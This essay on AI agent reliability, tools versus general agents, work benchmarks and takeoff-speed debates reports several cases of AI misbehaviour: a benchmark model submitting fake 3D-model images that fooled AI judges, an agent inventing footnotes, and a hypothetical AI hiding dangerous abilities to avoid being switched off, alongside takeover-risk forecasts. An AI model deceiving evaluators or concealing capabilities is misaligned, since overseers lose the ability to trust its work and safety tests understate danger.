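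Real jobs rarely divide neatly into steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses METR's time horizons, which measure a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, as measured by the time a person would need. The agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then its half-life. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If Monday's and Tuesday's work are equally long, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's would have only a 25% chance of completing both.

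The horizon at any other success rate *p* follows directly:

T(p) = T(50%) × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest 50% horizon of any public model at about 27 hours. By Ord's formula, that model could handle tasks of about 4 hours at 90% success and only 23 minutes at 99%. An employer who can tolerate at most one failure in a hundred could therefore rely on it only for tasks of 23 minutes or less, even though its horizon on a benchmark chart is more than three working days.

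### Where the half-life model fails

The formula implies that an 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found a larger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter. The ratio varies even more among later systems. METR measured Gemini 3.1 Pro at 5 hours 50 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 30 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about four. Claude Opus 4.6 measured 12 hours for 50% and 70 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about ten. Nobody has checked the 99% figure this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that doing so would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

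Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a re-analysis in which the chance of failure per minute falls as a task proceeds. The new curve has a second number, *k*:

Success at length t = 0.5^((t / T(50%))^k)

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. Values of *k* cluster around 0.6 for AI agents and around 0.37 for people. The table compares the two curves for a 27-hour horizon.

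| Required success | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |

The new curve fits the measured 80% horizons better and suggests that high reliability is even further away, but it raises the estimated chance of finishing a 108-hour task from 6% to 20%. Ord warns that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than this one and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long, or about 28 minutes here. The 99% horizon therefore ranges from 84 seconds to 28 minutes across the three curves, and the data are not enough to tell which curve is right.

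Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that horizon curves cannot show that agents make fewer mistakes as they get further into a task, even when the curves suggest a falling failure rate. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant within each task but is higher on some tasks than on others. The agent fails nearly all the long, hard tasks but still completes many of the long, easy ones, so its average success declines slowly with length. The resulting curve can look exactly like that of an agent that makes fewer mistakes as it works.

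METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on the same tasks and found that its reliability varied widely between them. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the reliable third could safely delegate them long before the average success rate across all tasks was high enough. This favours firms that break work into familiar tasks over firms that want an agent to handle any task that comes up.

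The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. If the failure rate per minute were constant, the longer tasks should carry fifteen times the risk.

Zhao tested whether the chance of finishing a job is the product of the success rates of its steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was given chains of simple sums in which each answer feeds the next. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 followed by 24 more. If steps failed independently at fixed rates, the model would do equally well on the shared steps. It got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs on the short chains but in only 573 of 800 on the long ones. A second model also did worse on the shared steps when the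 chain was longer. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These were small models on artificial problems, but the result suggests that long jobs can be harder than the reliability of their steps implies.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to the level it had on short chains. A person who checks the work halfway can therefore make it much more reliable, but the job then still needs that person.

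Agents that catch and repair their own errors would finish long jobs more often. If an agent errs on 5% of steps but repairs four errors in five, its effective error rate is 1%, and its success rate on a twenty-step job rises from 36% to 82%. A constant failure rate fit the results of 2025 agents well, which Ord took as a sign that they were poor at recovering from mistakes. People in METR's tests succeeded on about 50% of 90-minute tasks. A constant failure rate would imply 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been better than the agents at fixing errors, though a mixture of stronger and weaker participants would produce the same pattern.

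An agent can also make up for low quality with more attempts, a substitution that Kremer's model rules out. If an agent completes a job 36% of the time and attempts fail independently, at least one of five attempts succeeds 89% of the time. Someone still has to identify the successful attempt. Automatic tests can do this for much software, and a hacker can tell immediately which of a thousand attacks worked. A surgeon with five conflicting radiology reports has no similar test to show which one is right. Retrying also doesn't help with tasks that an agent fails every time.

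Ordinary work is usually harder to check than a benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the length of task agents can complete 80% of the time is 33 times as long when extrapolated from benchmarks as when OpenAI measures it in its own research work. Naam discusses the objection that some of OpenAI's internal tasks may have been impossible, which could explain part of the gap. Agents' success rates also vary widely between the steps of one job. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of the coding tasks for running finished models. A project that needed one of each would succeed about 20% of the time if the failures were independent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met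 the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Long waits and sudden adoption

METR's latest estimate is that 50% horizons double about every 3.6 months, so in the half-life model the failure rate halves in the same time. An agent that fails 10% of steps today would complete a twenty-step job 12% of the time now, 36% of the time in under four months, 78% in eleven months and 94% in eighteen. An employer who needs a 90% success rate would have to wait well over a year before the agent could replace a worker, and could then adopt it within a few months, even though the failure rate had fallen at a steady pace throughout.

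Employers must wait longer when mistakes do more damage. At that pace, the 90% horizon reaches any given length about 10 months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it about 22 months after. With a falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6), the waits are about 16 months and 3 years. The public sees this wait as part of the deployment lag, but much of that lag exists because the agent can't yet do the job reliably enough for these employers, not because managers are slow.

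Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) make a similar prediction from a different argument in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, AI is most useful when it can do several neighbouring steps in a row, so improving it at one step may bring little benefit until it is also good enough at the steps around it. They also find that AI is more likely to do a step in practice when it does the adjacent ones. That pattern fits their theory, but it would also arise if neighbouring steps needed similar skills.

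Even if adoption is sudden in each job, the economy as a whole may change gradually. Jobs differ in length, in how much harm errors do and in how easily someone can check the work, so they would normally become worth automating in different years, and total adoption would rise smoothly. Gans also finds that steady technical progress mostly changes the content of jobs gradually, but that work is reorganised abruptly when the number of distinct jobs changes or when firms adopt standard interfaces between tasks. A jump across many industries would require a shared bottleneck. If poor error correction keeps agents out of accountancy, logistics and law, one model that fixes it could make all three worth automating at about the same time, after years of little change in employment.

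## Can narrow tools transform the economy, or does that take general agents?

A firm can avoid many of the failures that spoil long jobs by giving AI only short, familiar tasks and having a person plan the work and check the results. If this worked across most of the economy, firms could automate it before anyone built an AI system that could run a project for months by itself. But the people who plan and check the work have to be paid and slow it down, so firms might replace them with general agents as soon as they could.

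### The case for tools

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the most detailed case for tools. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that buyers pay for services, such as a translated letter or a spacecraft design, and that no single service needs every ability a machine could have. An economy also needs to keep adding services. To develop one, people find out what users want, design and test a system, and improve it in use, and AI can take over these steps one at a time. Once AI services can build more AI services, together they can eventually do any task a person can, although no one system has all the abilities or pursues goals of its own. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services.

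Translation, one of his main examples, shows how a system can have broad knowledge without broad goals. A translator that knew all of history, chemistry and psychology would do better work, but its task would still end when it had translated the text. Training it harder for quality and speed would leave it with less spare capacity for anything else.

An AI that acts on its own can still be a service in this scheme if its task is bounded. Drexler argues that an agent with open-ended goals would add little to what the services already offered, so companies would have weak reasons to build one. He expects them to hand fast, tactical decisions to AI but keep strategic ones for themselves, because the stakes are higher and people have time to weigh advice.

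Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several co-authors proposed a stricter separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. A drug company could ask how likely a compound was to damage the liver, and its staff would decide what to do next. Bengio and his co-authors also want the system to serve as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. In proposing this second use, they assume that somebody will build agents anyway.

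### The case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that competition would push people out of decision-making. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. A rival that removes the overseer does not have this limit. Gwern also cites chess played by teams of people and computers. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used software to catch blunders. As the programs improved, the players mostly picked among the programs' suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

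Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An AI that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to think about a question can learn more from the same effort than one that receives a fixed set of data. And since an agent can always decline to act, the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. This argument holds for ability, but the best agent may not be worth the most to a buyer, who also has to consider what it might do wrong. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to use them to persist.

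In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which came out of several conversations with Drexler, AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that complex work divides as neatly as the services model needs. For example, while writing the comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay. Even where work does divide, the parts draw on many of the same mental abilities, so he expected developers to find it more efficient to build one system with those abilities than many specialised ones.

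Developers have since done much of what Ngo expected. A single large language model now translates letters, drafts contracts and writes code. But a general model can still do narrow work, and someone who asks it to translate a letter into French is using it as a tool. Drexler's update for language models, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, still presents general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. How long people will go on directing the work is still in dispute.

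Ngo partly agrees with Drexler about the order of events. He thinks AI services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman general system. For example, a program trained on court documents might imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. Ngo finds the services model much less convincing as a description of the more dangerous period that would follow.

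### What the human share costs

Suppose a consultant's report takes 100 hours, of which 20 go on agreeing the question with the client, dividing up the work and checking it. If tools do the other 80 hours' work instantly, the consultant can produce five reports in the time one used to take. If only 10 hours of human work remain, the consultant can produce ten. In general, when people must still do a share *f* of the work on each product, output per worker can rise to at most 1/*f* times its old level. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 argument about the limits of parallel processors.

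The ceiling depends on each report always needing the same 20 hours of human work. A firm might instead ask for ten machine drafts and spend less time briefing the machine. In the task-based model, if labour is the only input and everyone moves to the remaining human tasks, the ceiling becomes (1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ)). With σ = 0.3 and a fifth left to people, the ceiling would be a tenfold gain instead of a fivefold one.

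The gain for the whole economy is much smaller, because the economy also needs work done away from a desk. The table again uses Jones and Tonetti's example, in which cognitive work that people could do remotely accounts for a third of GDP. It shows the effect of tools that multiply the output of that work while people still do part of it.

| Share of cognitive work left to people | Cognitive output per worker | Gain in total output, σ = 0.3 | Gain in total output, σ = 0.5 |
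|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 times | 14% | 20% |
| One fifth | 5 times | 18% | 36% |
| One tenth | 10 times | 19% | 43% |
| None | Unlimited | 19% | 50% |

At σ = 0.3, tools that leave a fifth of cognitive work to people produce almost the whole gain that perfect agents would, because nursing, building and other physical work then limit output. In the table, cognitive workers stay in their old jobs. If they could move freely and do the other human work equally well, tools that left a fifth of cognitive work to people would raise output by about 34%, and perfect agents would raise it by 48%. General agents are therefore worth more when people can change occupation easily, or when σ is higher.

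On these figures, tools could bring about broad automation. Tools that did 80% of cognitive work would reach four times Davidson's 20% mark, though tools that always needed people could never reach his 100% mark. If confined to the same third of the economy, neither tools nor agents would bring growth of 20–30% a year unless their research also led to machines that could do the rest of the work.

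An individual firm faces different incentives. A law firm that still pays for a fifth of its old working hours could lose clients to a rival run by agents, which avoids most of that cost and can charge less, even if switching to agents added almost nothing to national output. Drexler may therefore be right that the economy would gain little from general agents, even if Gwern is also right that firms would compete to use them.

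### How large is the human share?

Most figures for the human share come from studies of how people spend their time. In a study published in 2016, Christine Sinsky and colleagues observed 57 American doctors for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27% of their working day face to face with patients and 49% on records and desk work. If only the time with patients had to remain human, output per doctor could rise to at most 3.7 times its current level.

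But the study recorded what doctors did, which may differ a good deal from what their patients needed. Some conversations could be shorter, and some desk work involves judgements that a hospital wouldn't want to delegate. If people had to do at least 10% of the work, the ceiling would be tenfold; at 50%, it would be twofold. Nobody has measured that minimum across the economy, so even a confident estimate of what tools could eventually do depends mainly on a guess about it.

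Checking is easier to measure. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI on professional work, recorded how long experts take to do a task and how long they take to review an AI's attempt. The OpenAI team drew the tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. For each task, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product based on their own work.

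On the 220 tasks in the public part of the test, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times as fast as the expert, in roughly four and a half minutes, but experts preferred it to the human version only 39% of the time. If the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt isn't good enough, the expected time is:

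4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

A 90-fold speed advantage thus shrinks to a time saving of 11%. If the expert keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough, the process is 1.39 times as fast as an expert working alone. Even if the model always succeeded, the process would be only about 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing the model's work takes 27% as long as doing the original work.

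These numbers probably overstate how much extra work checking adds in an ordinary office, because the reviewers were seeing each task for the first time and a manager would often review a colleague's work too. But the calculation leaves out the time it takes to write the request and the damage when a reviewer misses a serious mistake.

No one has measured coordination in a comparable way. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on communication between people or on extensive unwritten knowledge, and they put all the necessary context in the prompt. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length and it had to work out where to find data and how to approach the problem, so whoever writes a good prompt is evidently doing part of the job.

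The work that joins tasks together can also be surprisingly hard to automate. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher asked AI agents to do three of the researcher's own tasks. One was moving a finished article from a word processor to two websites, a tedious job that takes about two hours. An agent copied the main text to the first site but invented the footnotes. The researcher also expects the human part of a job to change as AI improves. If AI wrote better questions for a podcast, for instance, the hosts would still have to understand them and ask good follow-ups. How people divide their working hours among tasks today may therefore be a poor guide to the work they will have left.

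### Is coordination the weak link?

If coordination were the main obstacle, AI should do much better on separate tasks than on whole projects. GDPval covers separate tasks, while *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers whole projects. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the latter test from 240 freelance projects, mostly from the marketplace Upwork, such as designing a product, making an animation or analysing a data set. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

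| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A separate professional task | A whole freelance project |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects |
| Median human time | 5 hours (public tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Best result in 2025 paper | 47.6% as good as the expert's work or better | 2.5% acceptable to a client |
| Later result | Parity with experts by February 2026 | 16.1% in July 2026 |

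The two papers appeared within weeks of each other, yet their figures were 47.6% and 2.5%. Coordination explains at most part of this gap. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval covers work common to many professions, such as writing, web searches and administration, whereas freelance work includes far more design, audio and video. An agent that can't use 3D software will fail a furniture design task however well it plans.

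Both tests also leave much of the coordination to people. Like GDPval, the Remote Labor Index supplies a complete brief, and it excludes projects that require interaction with a client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful as scores on such tests rise, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole digital job. For example, Epoch AI noted that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them, yet the economic effects of AI were still muted.

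Scores on whole projects have risen quickly since. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* announced new Remote Labor Index results in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The previous top score was 4.17%.

Better models account for some of the rise, but the testers also changed how the agents worked. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a loop in which one AI role did the project and another played a demanding client. The client opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the money ran out. Fable 5 had up to $150 to spend on each project, and the other models had $50. American export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 of the 240 projects,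 but its score would still be 14.6% if it had failed the other 22.

The loop is modest evidence for Drexler. A fixed procedure coordinated two bounded roles, and no general manager had to decide how they should work together. The loop was also expensive. If Fable 5 had spent its whole budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $930, compared with the $633 that the professionals charged on average.

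The same update gives a reason to doubt that AI can do the checking yet. 新智元 reports that when the testers tried AI judges in place of human evaluators, the judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about two-and-a-half-fold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and the only way to catch the deception was to open the model and inspect its shape. Judging such work requires many of the same skills as doing it.

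Whether coordination needs a general agent depends on how predictable the work is. Ordinary software can send parcels between warehouses or match passengers with cars, because the same few decisions recur millions of times. A company entering a new country has to decide what the tasks are before it can assign them, and revise the plan when a supplier fails or a regulator objects. Ngo's objection is strongest for this less predictable kind of coordination, which neither test covers.

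Progress on the separate tasks looks gradual. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements from experienced workers on how well AI did over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found continuous improvement across a broad range of tasks and little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If that continues, the share of office work that tools can do will probably grow steadily, while people spend more of their time on the work that connects those tasks.

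### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis show that a narrow system can take over most of a person's job. The taxi drives itself, but the passenger chooses the destination and the company decides where and when the cars run. The taxi doesn't need to understand business or politics.

For years the economic benefit of self-driving cars was close to zero, because a car that needs an attentive driver saves no driver's wages, however well it drives. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, was completing demonstration routes by 2010, but its cars became reliable enough to run with nobody at the wheel only much later. The company could then stop checking every second of every journey and judge safety from the record of the whole fleet. The cars could now save wages because they had become more reliable at one task, without becoming more general.

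Waymo now gives hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to its own safety analyses. If a full-time taxi driver gives about 80 rides a week, 100,000 driverless rides a week equal the work of about 1,250 drivers.

People still clean, charge and repair the cars, and remote staff help when a car meets a situation it can't resolve. In 2023 each remote worker at Cruise, a rival that has since closed, looked after 15 to 20 cars. At that ratio, 5% to 7% of the original driving labour remains, so output per worker could rise at most 15- to 20-fold, and by less if you count the cleaners and mechanics too.

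Driverless cars still have trouble with unusual situations. Suppose police cars are holding back traffic on a freeway, and a driverless car tries to get around them as if they were obstacles. A human driver would normally understand why the police had stopped the traffic. The company could keep its cars off freeways while it worked on the problem, because the service can be limited to certain roads. A company run entirely by one AI system might not have a similar option.

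Driverless vehicles would be a very large success for a single tool, but they would raise world output only a little. Davidson puts driving at 5% of the value of cognitive tasks, which is about 2.5% of world output. At σ = 0.3, doing all of that work for free would raise output by about 1%. Tools could transform the economy only through many such successes, and each might need its own long effort to handle rare cases. General models shorten that effort where skills carry over from one task to another.

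### Can a collection of tools become dangerous?

A tool can do serious damage without having goals. In 2012 faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern links the loss to competition, since a high-speed trading firm could not use many human checks and stay profitable. People then struggled to find the fault before the losses grew, but the software did nothing to prevent them from switching it off.

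A collection of tools would be more worrying if it began to plan as a whole. Many smaller systems can jointly meet Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability, and a comprehensive set of services would meet it. But managers still do most of the planning as long as they choose the projects and pass the results from one service to the next.

Ngo expects competition to weaken that arrangement. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, a company has little reason to keep one. The separate services would then amount to one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

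Drexler acknowledges that connected services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and that people could use them to build dangerous agents on purpose. He thinks somebody will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it. His main safeguard is variety, because developers can test components separately and independent services can criticise and compete with one another. This requires AI systems that can judge each other's work well, but the AI judges that overrated freelance projects two- or threefold fell far short of that.

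The service that coordinates the others is probably the most dangerous. It would need a broad understanding of the world to assign work well in unfamiliar situations, and it could use every other service. It would replace the last of the human work, and it could also supply the planning and strategic awareness that the separate tools lack. A firm that wanted the final increase in productivity would then have to accept something close to a general agent.

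The danger from that coordinator would depend partly on how long it pursued one goal. A system that plans a single project and then stops has little use for lasting power. Ngo suspects that an effective coordinator would have to run for as long as its most complex plans took, and guesses that Drexler would propose dividing the coordinator itself into bounded services. Their disagreement would then depend on how well a divided coordinator could compete with a unified one. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't test this, because in both the AI's work ends when it hands over the finished product.

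## Why might the economy change visibly before AI becomes dangerous?

Before anyone can build an AI system that runs a whole company well, somebody will probably build one that runs it badly and occasionally needs a person to step in. Customers would pay a great deal for the worse version too. This is the basis of the best-known argument that the economy will change first, which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, made in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds".

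### A worse version comes first

Christiano's argument has three premises:

1. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI will exist before the powerful one does, because it is easier to build.
2. The slightly worse version will already be extremely valuable, with almost as much effect on growth and military strength.
3. People will use it.

If all three are true, growth accelerates before the most powerful AI exists. Christiano expects people to use the worse version because it would be so profitable. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, another company could have raised half as much to train one that would only transform the world, and then made enormous profits for six months. He thinks most past technologies fit this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

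This is the reasoning behind his criterion for a slow takeoff, which is that world output will double over "a complete 4 year interval" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects it to double over eight years before it first doubles over two. Output has to grow 9% a year to double in eight years and 19% a year to double in four, compared with about 3% now.

The name "slow takeoff" can mislead because, compared with his opponents, Christiano expects AI to change the world longer before the arrival of superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything). He also expects the takeoff to last only a few years, so governments could still fail to prepare.

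The criterion compares two rates of growth and doesn't measure danger. Using it to argue that the economy will change first requires assuming that an AI able to double world output in a year is about as capable as one able to overpower humanity. Christiano considers growth a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage. If a system could seize power without being able to double world output, the criterion wouldn't help predict when that system would arrive.

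Growth can also look sudden even when it meets the criterion. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is what people make plus what AI makes. In the table, people always make 100 units and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.5% |
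| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this counts as a slow takeoff. But growth is unremarkable in year 1, and the explosive year begins only two years after the 7% boom of year 2. If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, the four-year doubling would not finish in time and the takeoff would count as fast.

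The table leaves out weak links, which cast doubt on the premise that a slightly worse AI is almost as valuable. Christiano expects people to be adding little to a process by the time they leave it, so output won't jump when they go. That is plausible if the AI does every part of a job slightly worse than a person, but much less so if it does 95% of the parts superbly and cannot do the rest. In the task-based model with σ at 0.3, the parts that people still do hold output down until those parts are automated too. Current systems, which are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, look more like the 95% case.

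### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has warned about AI for decades, responded to the essay line by line in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano online. He agreed that a slightly worse system would come first but denied that it would have nearly the same impact. He argued that chimpanzees have almost all of the machinery of the human brain but far less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. Similarly, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

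Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could release much unused potential. He argued that AI companies do select for usefulness, and that if a cheap change would make a product ten times better, one of them will soon make it. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that a small change in design can add many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sides with Christiano here and gives the chimpanzee analogy little weight. The gradual improvement that Mertens and colleagues measured across thousands of work tasks also supports Christiano's view, though none of those tasks tests for dangerous abilities.

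Yudkowsky's objection about regulation applies even if AI improves gradually. He argued that rules and slow institutions already hold back much of the economy, so small gains in cleverness do little for growth. If AI could design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, trials and approvals would still take most of the time. If robots could build houses cheaply, planning laws would still prevent construction. Growth would therefore stay near its usual rate until an AI was clever enough to get around governments, and by then it would also be clever enough to destroy them. Yudkowsky imagined that the company behind the fatal system could have used the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators were due to approve it.

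Christiano named several industries where he saw more room for improvement, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. Some governments might refuse to let AI into them, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Yudkowsky pointed out that the whole developed world rejects open borders without having to coordinate, even though economists expect large gains from them.

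A single permissive country could make the change visible without meeting Christiano's criterion. Suppose a country with a fifth of world output welcomes AI while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. For world output to double in four years, that country would have to grow by 53% a year. If it grew by 20% a year, its boom would be the biggest economic news in the world, but world output would rise by only about a third in four years. Regulation is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt the four-year doubling than to doubt that there will be visible change.

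AI systems might also hide what they can do. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that wants to destroy humanity but is not yet able to. If it expects people to switch it off when they discover its abilities, its best plan is to pretend to be weaker, which would keep growth below what its real abilities allowed. But such an AI has little reason to hide profitable skills such as bookkeeping. If it hid only its dangerous skills, growth would still rise, but safety tests would understate the danger.

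Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AI that improves AI. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 more on average and runs away if each produces 1.001. Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. If some system could improve itself beyond control in a day, he argued, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and would already have done so.

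However, he thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or cannot for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. The same could happen in the wider economy. If hospitals, banks and governments hold back for years while models improve, a lot of unused ability will build up, and the premise that people use each weaker version as it arrives will be false.

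Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on. Both accepted that a year of 10% world growth, plainly caused by AI, would favour Christiano's view. Christiano thought this was very likely to happen before any catastrophe, but perhaps too late to help. Yudkowsky could not name a comparable event that would favour his view before the end of the world. Both expect growth to look ordinary for some time, so ordinary growth figures can't show which of them is right. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

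### What Christiano said in November 2026

In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems are pursuing goals and running the world, and that even an American president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, thinks AI companies should stop their work on algorithms immediately, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

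In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if developers don't slow down.

An early takeover is compatible with the claim that a worse version comes first, but it leaves that version very little time to change the economy. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and output first doubles within a single year in 2030. To meet the 2018 criterion, output must double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. If it grows by 3% in both 2026 and 2027, it has to grow by about 37% in both 2028 and 2029. If the first one-year doubling comes in 2029 instead, output has to grow by about 83% in 2028. A takeover in 2027 or 2028 would probably come before any such growth.

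The route to danger that worries Christiano most also needs little adoption by outside businesses, because a developer can automate its own research before most other companies have adopted AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry is the growing automation of AI development itself. Christiano also sees "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth.

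Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the timing, this is close to the world Christiano might have described in 2016. But the argument about order depends heavily on timing. If each generation of AI arrives a few months after the last, companies have only those few months to put the older version to work, while hiring, building and getting permission still take years. In 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky that he wouldn't trust his own forecast much if AI transformed the world as early as 2025, because some of its assumptions would have failed. His new dates are close to that. They are one person's judgement, but they weaken the support his 2018 essay gives to the view that the economy will change first.

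### Will companies automate ordinary jobs first?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also expect the economy to change visibly before AI becomes dangerous, but they start by asking where AI's economic value will come from. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they dispute the common view that AI will transform the world mainly by doing research and development (R&D). They use American figures to argue that R&D contributes less to growth than people suppose.

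| | R&D | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to growth in output per hour, 1988–2022 | About 0.4 points a year | 1.9 points a year in total |
| Yearly spending | $1 trillion (private R&D) | $5 trillion on capital investment |
| Spending on labour | 1 | About 20 times as much on labour in general |
| Rise in output from 1% more of it | About 0.12% | About 0.6% from 1% more labour |

The last row shows elasticities of output, which measure how much total output responds to more of one input. These differ from σ, the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Barnett calculate that even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, its elasticity would be only about 0.3, half that of labour. They conclude that automating labour in general is worth far more than automating research. A company also captures only part of the value of its own research, so it has even less reason to automate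 research first.

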